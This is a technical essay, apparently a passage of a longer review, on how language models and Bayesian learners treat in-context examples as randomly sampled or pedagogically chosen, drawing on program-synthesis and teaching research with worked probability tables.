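The exact percentages depend on these assumptions, and a real model may lean towards yes because the only label in the prompt is a yes, so the order of the four stories is the more useful prediction. A model that treats examples only as draws from the concept should answer the first and third stories differently but give the same answer to the third and fourth. A model that becomes cautious whenever a person is involved should accept the banana more readily in the fourth story than in the third, whereas a pedagogical learner would do the opposite.

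One demonstration is better than three here because three red fruits would reduce the banana's probability to 1.5 per cent even if they were drawn at random. If a helpful teacher chose them instead, the probability could be only slightly lower.

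## Could training teach a model to expect chosen examples, and would that help it?

A prompt rarely states who picked its examples or why, so a model usually has to rely on what it learned to expect in training. Ordinary text could plausibly teach it to expect chosen examples, because authors mostly pick examples to make a point. A textbook that explains what a drupe is might list the peach, the cherry and the olive, including the olive to show that a drupe need not be sweet. A model predicts such text better if it learns how authors choose their examples.

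How much better depends on the text. During training, a model incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Take the learner who saw one Dalmatian and gave the narrow meaning a probability of 1/2, 2/3 or 4/5, depending on its sampling assumption. Suppose that every training text comes from a helpful teacher, so that the narrow meaning is right in 4/5 of the texts that open with a Dalmatian. A model that gives the narrow meaning a probability of $q$ then has an average penalty, in bits, of

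$$-\tfrac45 \log_2 q \;-\; \tfrac15 \log_2 (1-q).$$

This comes to 1.00 bits for weak sampling, 0.78 for strong sampling and 0.72 for pedagogical sampling. Training therefore favours the pedagogical assumption, but only slightly, since moving from weak to strong sampling lowers the figure by 0.22 bits and moving on to pedagogical sampling lowers it by only another 0.06. Even if all text consisted of lessons, a model would gain much more from assuming that examples are drawn from the concept than from also assuming that they were picked to help.

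### Authors behind the text

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that models sometimes infer a rough picture of a writer's beliefs, goals and intentions from a text, and that this picture influences what the models write. Andreas illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, A, a third believe another set, B, and a third believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten statements that its author believes. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles without author labels. Of the articles it produced, 31 per cent fitted an A author, 33 per cent fitted a B author, and 36 per cent fitted only an author who believed both sets.

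These figures also indicate a sampling assumption. Suppose that A and B are the same size and don't overlap. After a run of A statements, a network that only ruled out impossible authors would still give equal probability to an A author and an author who believes everything, so its next statement would come from A three quarters of the time. Only $\frac12 \times (\frac34)^9$, or about 4 per cent, of its articles would contain nothing but A statements. A network that followed the size principle would produce such articles about a third of the time, which is close to the 31 per cent that Andreas found. Training on prediction alone seems to have taught this network something very like strong sampling. It couldn't have taught the network to expect statements chosen for a reader, because the authors listed their beliefs at random.

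Andreas also discusses an experiment by Lin and colleagues on questions that invite common misconceptions. With an ordinary prompt, about 38 per cent of a model's answers were true. The figure rose to 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20 per cent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. A model can evidently adjust its answers to fit the sort of person who seems to be writing. But these prompts differed in more than how they described the author, and they concern who is answering the questions, not who chose the examples.

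### Cooperative speakers in theory and practice

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, worked out what a perfect predictor could learn from authors who write to inform. Their speaker produces a text $z$ with probability

$$p(z \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\, I(z; w) - c(z)\big),$$

where $w$ is the state of the world as the speaker sees it, $I$ is the information that the text gives a listener about $w$, and $c$ is the cost of the text, such as its length. The information is the logarithm of the factor by which the text raises the listener's belief in $w$. Without the cost, this is therefore the same rule that the helpful teacher follows, with the same power $\alpha$.

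Such a speaker avoids redundancy. Someone who has just said "I have two cats" has no reason to add "I have a cat", because the first sentence entails the second, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. Merrill and colleagues prove that a sentence $x$ entails a sentence $y$ exactly when

$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)},$$

where the dollar sign marks the end of the text. In other words, saying $y$ after $x$ is as pointless as saying $y$ twice. A model that predicted these speakers perfectly would therefore contain information about meaning that no sentence states outright.

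Merrill and colleagues tested this on artificial texts about a world with only three possible states, using seven utterances. Simple statistical models partly recovered which sentences entailed which. But they doubted that the test would work on real language models, because people so rarely say the same sentence twice in a row that training does little to make a model's estimate of $p(yy)$ accurate. Counting sentences in a corpus would be impractical too. They estimate that ten-word sentences would require about ten million times as much text as GPT-3's training data.

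In a follow-up, *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran a version of the test on models as large as Llama-2-70B. The test detected entailment better than chance on several large datasets, but entailed sentences were more likely to follow, the reverse of the original theory's prediction. The reversal was generally stronger in models that predicted text better, though sentences with "and" or "or" tended to fit the theory.

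The reversal probably occurs because people repeat themselves more than the theory predicts. In six collections of text, including books, news and restaurant reviews, between 0.24 and 1.88 per cent of sentences followed logically from the five sentences before them. By a cautious estimate, the figure for an ideal speaker would be below 0.005 per cent. Repetition accounted for 44 per cent of the cases found, and summaries or conclusions for another 36 per cent. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that systematic errors in the models' probabilities could also have caused the reversal.

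If authors are this redundant in their sentences, they are probably redundant in their examples too. An ideal teacher of "fruit" would avoid listing three red fruits, but a real author might list them out of habit or because they came to mind first. A model trained on real authors' writing would be right to draw weaker conclusions from examples than the equations for an ideal teacher imply.

### Reasons to doubt the argument

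The words "strawberry", "cherry" and "raspberry" often appear near one another, so a model may also learn to predict the next item in a list simply from which words tend to occur together. It needs to account for the author's choice only where doing so improves on those predictions, and this may not happen often enough to affect training much.

A lot of text, such as inventories, server logs and tables of results, also lists items that nobody picked to illustrate a rule. Andreas concedes that some training text has no communicative intention behind it, and that automated processes produced some of the rest. A good predictor would presumably learn to expect different things from different kinds of document. Xie and colleagues' theory could be extended to cover this by treating lessons and shopping lists as separate hidden concepts. The model's expectations would then depend on which kind of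 document the prompt resembles, and a bare column of inputs and labels looks more like a dataset than a lesson.

Later training could also teach a model to expect examples that were not deliberately chosen. Suppose a developer trains a model further on prompts whose demonstrations are random rows from a dataset. If the model draws a narrow conclusion because those rows happen to look alike, training penalises it whenever the conclusion is wrong. With enough such training, the model should stop treating the choice of rows as evidence. The small networks that Garg and colleagues trained on random inputs are an extreme case, since weak sampling was the correct assumption for all their training data.

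### Building the expectation in

Researchers have built some systems to expect chosen examples, mostly in program synthesis, where a computer searches for a program that fits a user's examples. Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020) explain their approach in *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* using a row of four cells. Each program fills an unbroken stretch of one or more cells, so there are ten programs. Each example reveals whether one cell is filled or empty. Suppose the user first reveals that cell 2 is filled, and then that cell 3 is.

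Four programs fit the two revealed cells. The "literal listener" gives each a probability of 1/4, as a learner who assumes weak sampling would. The "pragmatic listener", which is the same as a pedagogical learner, also considers how likely a helpful user would be to reveal those two cells.

Take the program that fills only cells 2 and 3. The user could begin with any of four facts: cell 1 is empty, cell 2 is filled, cell 3 is filled, or cell 4 is empty. Each fact fits six of the ten programs, so they are equally helpful, and the user begins with cell 2 a quarter of the time. Next, the fact that cell 1 is empty would leave three possible programs, while the facts about cells 3 and 4 would each leave four. The chance of revealing cell 3 is therefore

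$$\frac{\frac14}{\frac13 + \frac14 + \frac14} = 0.3.$$

The same calculation for the other programs gives the following table.

| Cells filled | Chance of revealing cell 2 first | Chance of revealing cell 3 next | Both | Literal listener | Pragmatic listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.250 | 0.300 | 0.075 | 25% | 31% |
| 1 to 3 | 0.222 | 0.300 | 0.067 | 25% | 28% |
| 2 to 4 | 0.222 | 0.231 | 0.051 | 25% | 21% |
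| 1 to 4 | 0.200 | 0.231 | 0.046 | 25% | 19% |

The pragmatic listener favours the program whose ends the user has marked only because it assumes the user is trying to help. Strong sampling can't explain this preference. Every program has exactly four true facts, one for each cell, so a user who revealed true facts at random would be equally likely to reveal these two under any of the four programs.

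Pu and colleagues then tested both listeners with 48 people, who placed symbols on a grid of 49 squares to get a robot to reproduce patterns, out of 17,976 possible ones. People needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the pragmatic robot than with the literal one, and 77 per cent found the pragmatic robot easier to work with. Some said they marked the corners of a pattern for the pragmatic robot, but had to place extra pebble symbols to show the literal one where the pattern ended.

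The pragmatic listener's advantage depended on who gave the examples. When a simulated teacher gave them, the two listeners did not differ significantly in how many symbols they needed. If the examples are already very good, an assumption about how they were chosen may add little. A listener with a hand-made preference for patterns with fewer symbols came close to the pragmatic listener, needing 3.8 symbols from the simulated teacher compared with 3.3. A suitable prior can therefore provide some of the same benefit.

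In *Efficient Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Informative Specifications*, Vaduguru, Ellis and Pu (2022) point out that program synthesisers typically assume users pick examples at random. Literal and pragmatic listeners both did poorly when given random examples, so expecting a helpful user does not make up for examples that contain little information.

### Teaching rules for text

Ouyang and Frank studied a more realistic kind of concept, regular expressions. These are rules for matching text, such as "exactly five digits" or "anything in square brackets". They asked people to write examples that would teach four of these rules to a friend, and kept the results from 39 people. People often paired a string that fits the rule with a near miss, such as "[dog]" and "dog". In 102 of 130 groups of similar strings, a string that fits came first. Because the examples depend on each other and their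 order isn't arbitrary, a learner that treats them as random draws misses some of the information they contain.

Ouyang and Frank compared a Bayesian learner that assumes weak sampling with a pedagogical learner. The pedagogical learner did at least as well at every setting they tried. At one setting, it gave the correct rule a probability of 0.8, compared with 0.25 for the weak-sampling learner. It had no advantage when the teacher's power $\alpha$ was 1, which may mean that the human teachers were more selective than a teacher with $\alpha = 1$.

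The test was fairly easy, because the learners considered only the four rules and two similar alternatives for each. People mislabelled 6.6 per cent of their examples, and Ouyang and Frank suspect that such mistakes would especially harm a learner that expects a helpful teacher.

### Training on chosen examples

Comparing every possible rule with every possible set of examples soon becomes impractical. Vaduguru, Fried and Pu (2023), in *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers*, avoided this by training a network on examples that a helpful teacher would choose. They began with two small language models trained on 100,000 regular expressions and random strings. One guessed the rule from the examples, and the other proposed examples for a rule. For each new rule, they generated candidate examples and rival rules, then used Pu and colleagues' method to pick the example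 that best singled out the right rule. They repeated this step to build a set of examples for each rule, trained both models further on these sets, and began another round. The training used no human examples, but 40 human-written sets helped decide which round's model to use.

Eleven people then tried to convey a total of 340 regular expressions to three models, using up to ten examples per expression. Vaduguru and colleagues also gave these examples to GPT-3.5.

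| Model | Found the right rule |
|---|---|
| Trained on random examples only (the literal model) | 43.4% |
| Trained further on 400 sets of examples from people | 58.7% |
| Trained further on generated, informative examples | 66.1% |
| GPT-3.5, given the examples that people had written for the others | 7.4% |

Vaduguru and colleagues report a gain of 22.8 points over the literal model, a relative gain of 51.4 per cent (the rounded figures in the table give 22.7 points and about 52 per cent). The difference between the two models that received further training is small enough to be due to chance.

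This is good evidence that training can teach a model to expect chosen examples. When a network learns to predict rules from examples that a teacher chose, its predictions come to reflect the teacher's choices without a separate step of reasoning about the teacher. The literal model, which had learned from random examples, made poorer use of the ones that people had chosen with care. Some of the gain could still come from the additional training. Vaduguru and colleagues partly addressed this by starting again from a literal model that had trained for three times as long, and the informative examples still improved it.

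Two cases suggest that the new expectation is more than a preference for narrow rules. In the first, the rule was a 4 followed by at least two As. The literal model guessed "at least one A", while the model trained on informative examples found the right rule, presumably because someone who meant "at least one" would have shown a single A. In the second, the rule allowed any capital letters followed by two to four "i"s, but the only capitals in the person's examples were As and Bs. The literal model guessed the narrower rule, "As or Bs", while the other model correctly guessed the broader one, even though the size principle alone would favour the narrower. However, Vaduguru and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so they may not be typical.

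GPT-3.5 may have done poorly partly because, unlike the other models, it had not trained on this particular family of regular expressions. People could also see the other models' guesses and respond with better examples, whereas GPT-3.5 received examples meant to correct another model's mistakes. We therefore can't tell from its score how it assumed the examples were chosen. The result does show that carefully chosen examples were not enough for a general-purpose model of that time to find these rules.

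*Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to learners that adjust continuous numbers, as neural networks do in training. At each step, a teacher picks the most useful example from a small random batch. An ordinary learner adjusts its numbers to fit that example. The teacher-aware learner also adjusts them to make it more probable that a teacher would have picked that example over the rest of the batch. Yuan and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the teacher-aware learner learns faster than the ordinary one. But it knows which examples the teacher passed over, while a language model sees only the examples in its prompt and would have to guess at the alternatives.

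### The cost of a false assumption

All these gains depend on someone having chosen the examples to help. The Dalmatian case shows roughly how much worse a learner can do when nobody did. The table gives the rise in average penalty, in bits, when a learner sees one Dalmatian and makes the wrong assumption about how it was sampled.

| How the Dalmatian was really picked | Learner assumes weak sampling | Learner assumes strong sampling | Learner assumes a teacher |
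|---|---|---|---|
| Without regard to the word's meaning | 0 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| At random from what the word covers | 0.08 | 0 | 0.07 |
| By a helpful teacher | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0 |

The pedagogical learner's penalty is largest when the examples were chosen without regard to the concept, because it is too confident in the narrow meaning. Further rounds of reasoning increase the penalty, which is infinite at the stable solution if the word means "dog". Strong sampling, which treats the examples as random draws from the concept, is the safest assumption here because its penalty never exceeds 0.08 bits. It is a reasonable default for a model that is unsure where its examples came from.

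If the examples are random draws, further examples tend to correct the learner's overconfidence. Suppose the rule is "fruit", a quarter of all fruit is red, and the first example is a strawberry. The pedagogical learner will lean too far towards "red fruit", but each further draw has a 3/4 chance of being a fruit of another colour, which would rule out "red fruit".

Retrieval causes more trouble because it keeps returning similar examples. Suppose the question is about a Granny Smith, which is a green apple, and the closest matches a retrieval system finds in its store are three red apples labelled "yes". These examples are alike because they each resemble the question, so their similarity is not evidence about the rule. If "fruit" and "red fruit" start out equally likely, the Granny Smith should still have a 50 per cent chance of a yes. But a learner that assumes strong sampling puts the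 chance at 1.5 per cent, as it did for the banana after three red fruits. Two more red apples would lower it to about 0.1 per cent. A pedagogical learner could be even more confident that the answer is no.

The mistake is often harmless, because a narrow rule that fits the retrieved examples will usually cover the question too. Similar examples can also contain useful information, which may be why they improved GPT-3's answers to factual questions. The mistake is most likely to matter when the examples share a feature that the question lacks, or when the conversation moves on to a different kind of item.

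### Mistaking a demonstration for a lesson

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse to assume someone is teaching when they are just doing a task, or to miss that they are teaching. In their example, a robot watches a person walk and has to work out whether it may walk on the grass. The pavement is always allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a person who isn't teaching is equally likely to use either, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

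Suppose that the person takes the pavement, and that both possibilities were equally likely beforehand. A robot that assumes nobody is teaching gives "grass is allowed" a probability of

$$\frac{\frac12}{\frac12 + 1} = \frac13.$$

A robot that assumes the person is teaching gives this possibility a probability of 0. If the person was not teaching, that robot is certain of something that is false a third of the time. If the person was teaching, a robot that does not make this assumption only has an unnecessary doubt.

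Milli and Dragan prove a general result for any task in which person and robot share the same payoff. Let T stand for teaching and L for literal behaviour, which means simply going about the task. Write $U_{TL}$ for the payoff when the person is teaching and the robot expects literal behaviour, and likewise for the other combinations. Then

$$U_{TT} \ge U_{TL} \ge U_{LL} \ge U_{LT}.$$

The first and last steps hold because each robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it expects. The middle step holds because a teacher's demonstrations are at least as useful to the literal robot as ordinary behaviour is. So a robot that mistakes ordinary behaviour for teaching never does better than one that makes the opposite mistake.

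Part of that difference comes from the person, though, since a teacher gives better demonstrations. A robot can't choose who demonstrates, so the two assumptions should be compared by how much the robot would lose under each with the same person. The proof doesn't show which loss is larger. In the Dalmatian table, mistaking random draws from the concept for a teacher's choices loses 0.07 bits, and mistaking a teacher's choices for random draws loses 0.06, so the difference can be slight.

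Data from real people give a stronger reason for caution. Milli and Dragan used an experiment by Ho and colleagues in which 60 people moved across a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Some people just played, while others knew that a learner would study their route. The robot had to infer which colours were safe. As the theory predicts, the pedagogical robot did significantly worse with people who were just playing than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. The literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogical one with people who were teaching, but that difference was not significant.

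One reason is that people who are asked to teach don't always behave like the model of a teacher. That model fit better than the literal model for only 70 per cent of them. In simulations with this mix of people, the pedagogical robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The mix explains only part of the result, because at 90 per cent the pedagogical robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one. Real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways.

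As a remedy, Milli and Dragan blended the two models so that the robot could allow for both kinds of behaviour. The blend predicted people's moves far better than either model alone, but it did not improve the robot's inferences. Their small example shows that better prediction can make inference worse. In it, one model gives nine observed actions four times the probability that another does, but it gives the true goals behind those actions a joint probability of only 1/8, compared with 4/27 for the other (after correcting a slip in the printed calculation).

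A model could become better at predicting which examples authors give without becoming better at inferring what the examples illustrate, which complicates the argument from authored text. Language models are partly protected against this because text often goes on to state the rule or apply it to a new case, so training penalises wrong inferences as well as poor predictions of the examples. But this protection is weaker when the prompt differs from the training text. Inferences that work well for textbook examples could be badly overconfident for ten random rows from a spreadsheet.
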